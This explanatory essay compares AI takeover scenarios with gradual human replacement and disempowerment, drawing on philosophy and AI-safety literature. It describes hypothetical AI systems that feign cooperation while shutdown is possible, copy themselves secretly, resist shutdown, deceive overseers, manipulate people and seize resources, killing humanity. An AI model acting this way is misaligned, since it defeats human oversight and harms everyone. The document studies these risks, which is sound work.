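# Human extinction and AI: how replacement scenarios differ from loss-of-control scenarios

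## What does "human extinction" mean if AI outlives us?

Human extinction, in its plainest sense, is the death of the last member of *Homo sapiens*. Artificial intelligence (AI) is unusual among the possible causes because the machines might keep running afterwards, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind. Researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's entire future, describe two broad routes to this outcome. In one, AI systems escape human control and take power. In the other, people gradually hand over their work and institutions to AI and then dwindle, without any machine attacking them. Writers use "extinction" for both, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

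In one possible takeover, a company trains a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, but whose goals differ slightly from those its makers intended. The system cooperates while its makers can still switch it off, but copies itself onto computers they do not know about. Then it cuts power and communications across several continents and releases a handful of engineered pathogens, and within a year nobody is alive. The system goes on building power stations, factories and eventually spacecraft.

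In the displacement scenario, extinction takes longer and no machine ever disobeys an instruction. Firms replace staff with AI systems because the systems cost less, and firms that keep their staff lose customers. Ministries and armies do the same for similar reasons. People live on state payments, enjoy very good entertainment and have few children. Several centuries later, the last person dies in bed in a care home that machines run well, and the machines continue doing research and shipping goods.

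Both the takeover and displacement scenarios require advanced AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), for systems that can automate most of what people do, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), for systems that surpass the brightest human minds in every domain. Alignment is the technical problem of making such a system act according to its operators' goals. The takeover scenario involves a misaligned system, whereas in the displacement scenario humanity loses its place even if every system is aligned with whoever operates it.

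A loss-of-control scenario is one in which AI systems act outside human control and against human efforts to regain it. An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. In a replacement scenario, humanity declines or disappears and AI systems carry on civilisation, without any attack or seizure of power. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the course of civilisation. It happens before the last person dies in both takeover and replacement scenarios, over days or months in a takeover and over generations in a replacement. People could in principle live on for a long time afterwards.

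### Five definitions of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. In the magazine commentary *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres asked what the signatories meant by "extinction".

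Torres counts at least six kinds of extinction and works with three of them. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* dies out permanently. Final extinction occurs when the species dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs when there are successors, but they lack an attribute, usually consciousness, that the person judging thinks they ought to have. Torres applies the scheme to the familiar example of an AGI that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AGI is itself a successor. It is also normative extinction for anyone who thinks a successor should do something more worthwhile than make paperclips.

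In March 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a simpler pair of terms. He uses "human extinction" to mean that the population falls to zero for both *Homo sapiens* and the wider human lineage, which includes descendant species, post-humans and uploads (human minds running on computers). "Total extinction" means that no Earth-originating intelligent life remains, including AI systems. Human extinction could therefore happen without total extinction if AI took over and kept a civilisation going, or if another animal later evolved high intelligence and built what MacAskill calls a *Gorilla sapiens* civilisation.

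| Definition | Takeover story | Displacement story |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* is gone for good | Yes | Yes |
| Final extinction: the species is gone and has no successors | No, the AI system succeeds it | No, the AI systems succeed it |
| Normative extinction: successors lack something they ought to have | Depends on the machines, for instance on whether they are conscious | Depends on the machines in the same way |
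| Human extinction (MacAskill): no *Homo sapiens*, descendants or uploads | Yes | Yes, unless some people became uploads or post-humans |
| Total extinction (MacAskill): no Earth-originating intelligent life | No | No |

The two columns are nearly the same because all five definitions depend on who exists at the end, and both scenarios end alike. The normative row could differ in practice. A takeover leaves the world to a system whose goals went wrong, while displacement leaves it to systems that people designed, bought and kept because they liked the results. Those systems might be better successors, but they still might not be conscious, and whether their future would have any value is a separate question. MacAskill's last row also depends on whether software counts as "life". Someone who thinks it can't would enter "yes" in both columns.

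The takeover and displacement stories can be told apart only by how extinction happens. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. In one of its cases, an ASI attacks with drones or synthetic pathogens. In another, an ASI convinces everyone that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years. The processes are very different, but the condition afterwards is the same. Torres also cites the philosopher David Benatar's distinction between killing-extinction, which is roughly involuntary, and dying-extinction, which is not. The takeover story is a killing-extinction, but the displacement story fits neither label well. Nobody is killed in it, and although couples chose how many children to have and firms chose their suppliers, nobody chose extinction.

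The 2023 commentary also accuses transhumanists and longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the very long-run future) of caring only about final and normative extinction, and of being fundamentally indifferent to the fate of the species. Torres has quotations that support this for particular people, but it looks too strong as a claim about everyone in those movements. MacAskill, one of the people Torres names, explicitly said that someone could treat the extinction of *Homo sapiens* by a superintelligence as the most important thing to prevent. The definitions are useful even if the accusation is too broad, because two people can both oppose "human extinction" and want opposite futures.

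### Who counts as humanity

MacAskill's concept of the human lineage already extends beyond *Homo sapiens*, and some writers go further. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life and uses the same phrase in his definition of existential risk. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, in a 2021 paper, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not.

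Torres argues that under these definitions, an ASI could kill all eight billion people without causing human extinction, if extinction means only that humanity once had members and later has none. Bostrom's definition counts an ASI as part of humanity because it is intelligent and comes from Earth, so humanity would still have a member. Greaves and MacAskill's wording gives the same result if the ASI counts as a descendant and has the moral status of a person. The killing would still be a horrible catastrophe, but in Torres's terms it would be closer to genocide than to omnicide, the murder of everyone.

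Whether humanity counts as extinct depends heavily on what "descendant" means, and the meaning varies even within one author's work. The 2021 wording could admit AI systems as descendants. MacAskill's 2025 wording admits uploads but treats a civilisation that AI runs after a takeover as one without humans. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* describes a borderline case in which someone uploads a conscious mind to a supercomputer, where it clones itself into a large population that thinks much faster than biological people and quickly takes over. By MacAskill's 2025 definition, the human lineage would survive this even if every biological human then died. Amadori and colleagues quote a stranger case from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which the AI keeps bioengineered human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. These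 creatures are related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, and it is unclear whether they would count as descendants.

Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, compares definitions of humanity more systematically. She starts with the obvious one, that humanity is all living humans, and tests it against several bleak futures. In one, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In others, a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government makes every life wretched. She suspects most people would say humanity had not survived in these cases, even though *Homo sapiens* had.

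On another reading, which she finds in Ord, humanity is something like a continuing cooperative enterprise, which depends on people working together and stays the same thing even after every individual in it has changed. The philosopher Johann Frick describes a case that supports this reading. Generations follow one another, but each starts from scratch with no knowledge that the others existed. Frick says the species survives in this case, but much of what people mean by "humanity" does not. One could also identify humanity with its capacities and achievements, such as reason, science, art and flourishing. Machines might have all of those, so on this account humanity could continue with no humans in it.

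Finneron-Burns, by contrast, defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She concludes that humanity ends if AI systems or uploads replace people, even if the machines can do everything people could. To explain why bodies should matter, she borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. People may still care that their own kind does science, even if which species does it may not matter from the cosmic point of view.

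These options distinguish the two stories in a way that the table did not. If humanity is the species, it ends in both stories when the last person dies. If it is a cooperative enterprise that machines can join, a takeover ends it, while displacement arguably continues it, because the machines inherit the archives, laws and half-finished projects of people who worked beside them. On Finneron-Burns's definition, displacement could end humanity while billions of people are still alive. Her examples include a population so dependent on technology that it has lost its intelligence, which might happen in the displacement story.

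Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, starts instead from the branch of metaphysics that asks what sort of thing each of us is. Animalists hold that a person is a human organism. On the psychological approach, a person is a mind or self, which might in principle outlast the organism. Sauchelli argues that anyone who describes AI as a threat to "us" needs an account of "us" that is broad enough to include our evolutionary descendants but narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI.

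For an animalist, no non-biological AI system can be one of us, so both scenarios involve our extinction. Less plausibly, animalism also implies that we would go extinct if a poisoned environment forced people to replace everything but their nervous systems with machinery, even if the procedure worked and everybody remembered their childhood. On the psychological approach, the answer depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, AI systems on ordinary computers cannot be one of us. If functionalism is right, and having a mind depends on how a system works whatever its material, then an AI system with the right mental life could be one of us.

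Sauchelli describes cases in which such systems are blameless. They try to help people after an environmental catastrophe and fail, or a pandemic they had no part in kills everyone. A functionalist of this kind would have reason to think it better for humanity if these systems survived than if nobody at all remained. Sauchelli treats the conclusion as conditional and doubts that digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness.

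Even if functionalism is true, an AI system could have the right sort of mind to belong to our kind without carrying on the memories or plans of any person who ever lived. Our kind would then survive even though every individual human had died.

Sauchelli also objects that the feeling of kinship Finneron-Burns appeals to needs some further justification before it should guide policy. That is fair, but the objection applies about equally to her rivals, who also need to justify valuing reason or moral agency. Finneron-Burns's appeal to what many people care about is a weaker part of her case, because it rests largely on her own impression of them.

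### Where the line between the scenarios falls

Most arguments that AI might take over don't assume it would be hostile, so hostility doesn't reliably separate takeover from replacement. Amadori and colleagues collect several standard statements of these arguments, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The AI doesn't hate you, neither does it love you." His point is that people consist of atoms it can use for something else. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that a superhuman machine would be more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal than because of any feeling about them. Both remarks rest on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Torres summarises without endorsing the doom scenarios that others build on it. The thesis is that a wide range of final goals imply the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. A system with almost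 any aim could use the land and energy that people live on, and would have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

The takeover and displacement stories differ in whether AI systems act against human control. In the takeover story, the makers would stop the system if they could, but it prevents them. In the displacement story, people can always switch the systems off, but nobody does, because any firm or government that did so alone would lose out to its rivals.

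Some cases are hard to classify as either replacement or loss of control. Amadori and colleagues describe two ways in which essential infrastructure could come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody dares to shut it down. In the first, which they call reliance, organisations delegate more and more because the systems are effective and their competitors are delegating too. In the second, manipulation, an AI system deliberately embeds itself in a power grid or in people's personal lives to make itself harder to remove. Reliance belongs to a replacement scenario and manipulation to a loss of control, but an engineer inspecting the grid afterwards might not be able to tell which had happened.

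The ASI that talks humanity out of having children raises the same difficulty. Humanity keeps control if the ASI's arguments are good and people freely accept them, but loses it if the ASI exploits weaknesses in human psychology, even though the 120 years are peaceful. A story can also become a loss-of-control scenario partway through, even if it wasn't one before. This would happen in the displacement story if people tried, late on, to take back the ministries and the AI systems blocked them.

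Published labels do not follow this distinction, and one of them can mislead. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, and they use "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will automate some or most human tasks without transforming civilisation. In this view, states and markets persist, people stay in the economy at least as owners of capital and consumers, and nothing like human extinction occurs. They place under it the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects AI to change jobs and create new ones, as well as essays by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

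Amadori and colleagues place both the takeover story and the displacement story under the "extinction doctrine". This category ranges from a sudden hostile takeover to a gradual ceding of control. Its name can mislead, because it includes outcomes in which people survive in permanent subjugation. "Loss of control" can mislead too. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in a Senate statement that their paper quotes, warned that humanity may also lose control "by gradually handing it over". In his sense, people can lose control even if no AI system ever resists a human instruction.

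## How would humanity lose control to AI systems?

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 wording, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), was "no clear path to regaining control". "Extremely costly" covers more cases. For example, a country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on AI would have a clear path to regaining control, since it could switch the systems off, but both services might collapse if it did.

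Loss of control has no agreed definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several other definitions, some based on control and some on oversight, and finds no consensus.

### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition also distinguished passive from active loss of control, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competition or trust in the systems' judgement, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to realistically oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems get round or oppose human oversight,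 which they may do by design or because the behaviour developed unintentionally.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active from passive loss of control in a footnote. Its section on loss of control covers the active kind, while a separate section on human autonomy covers over-reliance on AI. That section cites a clinical study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis.

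Passive loss of control has the same causes as replacement and looks the same for a long time. A minister who signs whatever the budget system proposes, and couldn't explain the figures, has passively lost control even though the system would obey if she overruled it. Many officials in the displacement story are in her position. In replacement, humanity also declines or disappears. After a passive loss of control, a large and comfortable population could instead live for thousands of years under an administration nobody understands.

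*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) bases its definition of control on the "setting and getting of goals". By this definition, people can lose control by degrees, to AI far below superintelligence, and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. This describes the minister's position well, but it probably also describes a good deal of ordinary bureaucracy, so it does little to identify what would be new about an AI takeover.

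### The takeover argument

The case for expecting active loss of control has a standard statement. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out as six premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. By 2070, he suggests:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They will also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
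2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
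6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith gave each a rough probability and estimated about a 5% chance that all six would hold by 2070. He calls that figure highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Carlsmith expects planning systems mostly because they would be useful. Running a company means choosing steps towards a distant result and revising them as things change, and an AI system that could do this would be very valuable. He is less sure that the work requires a single system with its own objectives. One program might draft business plans, another predict their earnings, and a third predict whether a panel of people would judge them ethical. The combination would still plan, even though no component would be pursuing the company's success. People could do some of the checking, but he expects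 pressure to automate that too as they become the slowest part of the process.

The third premise concerns misaligned behaviour, which in Carlsmith's sense means competently pursuing the wrong objective, as distinct from an ordinary breakdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways it can arise. First, developers may specify a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

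Mistakes like these matter more if the system has reasons to seek power, and the instrumental convergence thesis implies that almost any objective would give it such reasons. Carlsmith contrasts a planning system, which might work against the people trying to correct it, with nuclear contamination, which is only hard to clean up.

An AI system could do great harm without being hostile to anyone. Suppose a company builds a very capable system to prove mathematical theorems, and it ends up with the objective of proving as many as possible. More computers mean more theorems, so it buys chips, then chip factories, then power stations. Its solar farms spread over cropland and its cooling plants drain the rivers. Food becomes scarce and people starve. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues more generally that a superintelligence would take any resources it wanted that humans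 were using. People would try to switch the system off, which would give it a reason to oppose them even if it had been indifferent to them before.

Any attempt to correct the problem comes between the fourth and fifth premises. A trillion dollars of damage would be hard to miss, so the argument has to explain why people would still fail to stop the systems responsible. Carlsmith argues that the systems would work to undermine those efforts, and that enough failures, or capable enough systems, could leave people permanently disempowered, with resistance no longer able to reverse the outcome. The premise concerns the combined effect of all the systems, so no single one has to rule the world. This is probably the least secure part of the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) insists that each step from an initial failure to an existential outcome needs its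 own evidence, including the steps at which intervention and recovery fail.

Recent restatements rely less on a deadline and more on things that researchers can test. Uuk and colleagues keep the instrumental reasoning but break the danger down into eight properties:

- agency
- autonomous replication
- goal misgeneralisation, as with the coin
- persuasion
- reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective through a loophole
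- self-preservation
- situational awareness, such as recognising a test
- strategic deception

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires AI systems with the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The environment matters because the people deploying a system largely determine it. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, whatever its objectives.

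### Sudden and slow takeovers

The argument doesn't depend on a fast takeover, although the one at the start of this account happened within a year. Carlsmith says he is less focused than some earlier writers on a very rapid jump in capabilities or on one actor dominating the world. A slow takeover might involve millions of systems that people have put in charge of large parts of the economy and the armed forces, and each system would need to be only about as capable as a person.

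A sudden takeover leaves little time for correction, but it requires a very large lead in capability. A slow one requires a smaller lead and would probably produce warnings. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale that grades losses of control by severity and how hard they are to interrupt. A "bounded" loss is severe but people can still end it, while a "strict" loss is severe and persistent. A slow takeover could involve several bounded losses before a strict one, and each would be a chance to change course. By then, though, hospitals and power grids might depend on the systems, which would make changing course much harder.

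In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an overt takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence. In an accumulative one, AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Unlike a slow takeover or a replacement, this collapse need not leave AI systems running a civilisation.

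The speed and outcome of a takeover can also vary separately. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne point out in a reply to critics that AI systems might slowly accumulate power and only then destroy humanity all at once. Halfway through, such a takeover could look very much like a replacement.

### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the argument for existential risk from AI to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then identify four main ways humanity could survive for the next few thousand years.

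In a technical plateau, people never build extremely powerful AI because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, people could still survive through alignment, where the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable any system whose goals do.

Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for all four. AI could speed up research on AI, and large numbers of human-level systems might be dangerous enough without any further breakthrough. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country and company would have a reason to defect. They suggest that a major accident might lead to a ban, but cars remain legal even though car accidents kill more than a million people a year. They expect competition for scarce resources to make alignment difficult, and they expect that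 oversight would have to be almost perfectly reliable for a very long time.

They treat the four stories as successive layers of safety, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. The table gives their worked examples. Each layer's entry is the chance that it succeeds if all the previous ones have failed. The last column is the chance that all four fail, which is the product of the four chances of failure.

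| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The inputs are illustrative, but the arithmetic shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the risk. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to keep the total risk no higher than 5%. The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list may be missing some survival stories, which would make the result an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the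 risk by much.

The result also differs from the probability of an AI takeover, because humanity could survive a takeover by Cappelen and colleagues' definition. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They don't count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free to run their own lives.

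Replacement fits the model less well. The alignment and oversight layers guard against systems with destructive goals, but the replacement scenario has no such systems, so every AI in it could pass every inspection while humanity dwindled. Cappelen and colleagues say their framework can include a slow extinction caused by relatively low-powered AI, because a technical plateau would then have failed to protect humanity. That places the scenario in the model but doesn't explain how alignment or oversight would prevent it.

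### Objections and replies

Many objections to the takeover argument concern goals. A system whose only goal is to translate a document this afternoon has no use for a power station, and it isn't obvious that future systems will have longer-term goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow challenges the instrumental step more generally. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), his result is that choosing an agent's desires at random biases it towards particular choices but guarantees none of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the same step by distinguishing the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. For example, a billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, but few people organise their lives around getting it.

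*The Veto Variable* replies with an argument that doesn't depend on which goals are typical. If a goal takes time to achieve, the system must keep running until it is finished, so an early shutdown counts as a loss. This seems right, but it gives the translation system a reason to avoid shutdown only until this afternoon, and avoiding shutdown is far from seeking power over humanity.

A better reply is that companies won't choose AI systems' goals at random. Cappelen and colleagues point out that developers are trying to build AI workers for companies, which need systems that pursue a firm's success over long periods, often at a rival's expense. Even if one system left Earth without hurting anybody, its makers would go back to work on a system they could use. In their reply to critics, they add that systems might have stronger reasons to seek power if people constantly replaced them and frustrated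 their goals. These replies make the argument depend on what companies train and how they treat the resulting systems, so it is less general than a claim about all intelligent agents but easier to check.

Conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since states have conflicting goals and rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this point but answer that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power. Humanity might have no way to deter AI systems far stronger than itself.

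According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts think AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed for loss of control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Sienicki and Sienicki express the disagreement as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, limit and interrupt them. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Even a widening gap would not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards might be stronger than necessary.

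Cappelen and colleagues are more pessimistic because small risks add up. Nearly every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. If the risk of destruction were a constant 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. They concede that AI could also improve safety, but expect new capabilities to sometimes outpace the safeguards.

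However, the annual risk might fall over time, and if it fell quickly enough, the total risk could remain small however long humanity lasted. Dung suggests that humanity could also survive if aligned AI systems kept misaligned ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story, but warn that it could fail if the systems fought instead of bargaining, or if making a system safe also made it weaker than its rivals.

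Critics also argue that talk of takeover benefits AI companies, because it makes their products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from the harm those products already do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who questioned in June 2023 how much serious attention to give worries about existential risk.

An argument's premises can be true whatever the motives of the people making it, but those motives are a reason to check the evidence carefully. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that influential studies of dangerous AI behaviour probably over-represent striking results, because null results attract less notice. Three of the paper's six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the team rates the evidence for loss of control, from systems available up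 to mid-2025, as only "weakly plausible". They also advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, which is part of what the critics ask for.

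## How could AI replace humanity without a takeover?

Competition could remove people from the world without any machine attacking them. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this might happen, both involving uploads, which are human minds running on computers.

In one scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", an upload rents programs instead of using its own skills. It starts with one to do its accounts, then adds one to write its letters, and eventually one to run its personal life. Each step makes it more productive, so uploads that keep doing these tasks themselves lose out over time. Eventually the economy might consist of sophisticated combinations of rented programs, with no conscious beings left in it. In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because rivals would get ahead while they spent time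 on music or friends.

Both scenarios work by selection, which requires only that some agents put more of their resources than others into growing or copying themselves, and that their copies do the same. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends part of its income on music and parties, and its wealth grows by 2% a year. The other reinvests everything and grows by 3%. After 500 years the first group is about 20,000 times richer than it was, but it owns less than 1% of the total. Bostrom distinguishes this outcome, in which the losers survive with a shrinking share, from the usual evolutionary one, in which they run out of resources and die.

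People today mostly escape this pressure, for reasons that Bostrom thinks may be temporary. Couples have fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. Bostrom estimates that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate of about *t*<sup>2</sup>, while unrestrained copying grows like *e*<sup>*t*</sup>. Average income would eventually fall to roughly the cost of running a copy, leaving uploads with nothing to spend on hobbies.

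Bostrom considers whether art and play might survive as ways to advertise fitness, as a peacock's tail does, but he doubts it. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a digital mind directly would have even less use for display. Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario, but he argues that past progress is weak evidence against them, partly because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where things have gone well so far, no matter how many other planets failed.

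The rise of agriculture is one historical precedent. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives it as an example of an "evolutionary future", a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also sicker and worse fed than foragers. Most people would probably have voted against the change, but no vote was possible, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming.

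Modern societies do survive inefficient choices. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Assadi suspects that this freedom depends on unusual conditions. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate each inefficient practice. Competitive pressure would also weaken under a world government, under strong agreements between states, or if defence became so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals.

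### Institutions that needed people

Bostrom's scenarios depend on uploads, which don't exist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about existing companies, governments and cultures. It says these institutions serve people fairly well because they have never been able to run without human participation. People influence them deliberately, by voting or going on strike, and also just by being necessary. The second kind of influence is hard to notice because it has never been absent. If AI takes over the work, that influence disappears, and the deliberate kind weakens because institutions no longer need the people who vote or strike.

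The economy is the simplest case. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, truck drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and, unless governments redistribute a great deal, the spending power that gave companies a reason to make what they wanted. More and more of the economy could then consist of AI-run firms supplying each other.

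Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may do the harder tasks as well. The economic part of the argument probably depends most on this assumption. If people keep a large set of jobs that AI can't do, or that customers want a person to do, they will keep earning wages. But rising wages would not show that this will happen, because in one model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

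Companies have many reasons to replace workers with AI. An AI system works all night, and a firm that needs a thousand more can copy it. Employing a person involves payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. People's expectations can also speed up replacement. A student who thinks AI will soon do translation has little reason to spend five years learning it. Clients then have fewer good translators to choose from, and the AI looks better by comparison.

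Replacement may start well before AI competes with people on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with colleagues who use AI assistants. If those colleagues get more done but let the assistant shape their judgements, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people value, even while all of it is still credited to humans.

Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competing to spread, as genes do. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, while others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now, even harmful ideas have needed living people to pass them on, so those that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume culture could remove that limit, allowing an ideology to keep spreading after it had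 harmed everybody who believed it.

One example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting would then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The case shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. The harm was small, and people were still able to step in. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this behavior.

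Faster cultural change would make it harder to intervene. Societies took decades to learn to be wary of spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce new versions of both more quickly than people learn to recognise them. It could also give people things they rarely get from each other, such as unlimited patience. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries they live in.

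### A state that stops needing its taxpayers

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Taxes are the easiest way to see what happens when states stop needing people, and the example below uses invented figures.

Suppose a country collects 100 billion a year, 80 billion from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on profits. The finance minister considers cutting 5 billion from schools and clinics. A sicker and less educated workforce would eventually earn 10% less, so the state would lose 8 billion in wage taxes. The cut would leave the state 3 billion worse off, so a minister who cares only about revenue decides against it.

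Thirty years later, AI does most of the work. The state collects 300 billion, with 285 billion coming from the profits of AI companies and 15 billion from the remaining wages. The same cut saves 5 billion, but a 10% fall in wages now costs only 1.5 billion, so the state comes out 3.5 billion ahead. If the AI companies threatened to move a tenth of their business abroad, the state would stand to lose 28.5 billion, so the minister would give their concerns priority.

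The country in this example is three times richer and could easily afford good schools. It has lost only the financial reason to pay for them. Voters might still insist on good schools, and the minister might be a decent person. But many families now live on payments from the state, which gives the state power over them that it didn't have when it relied on their taxes for revenue.

Something like this has happened in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and don't need much from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't depend on taxpayers. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose interest in doing so, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most Saudi citizens live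 fairly comfortably but have very little say in how their country is run, which is better evidence for lost influence than for lost welfare. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its citizens have kept both their influence and their welfare. The comparison suggests that political institutions matter at least as much as where the money comes from.

Governments depend on people for more than taxes. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could do much of that work without the risk of refusal, and could stop a protest before it grew. Courts and ministries might also come to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, to the point where citizens would need an AI system to find out what the law is.

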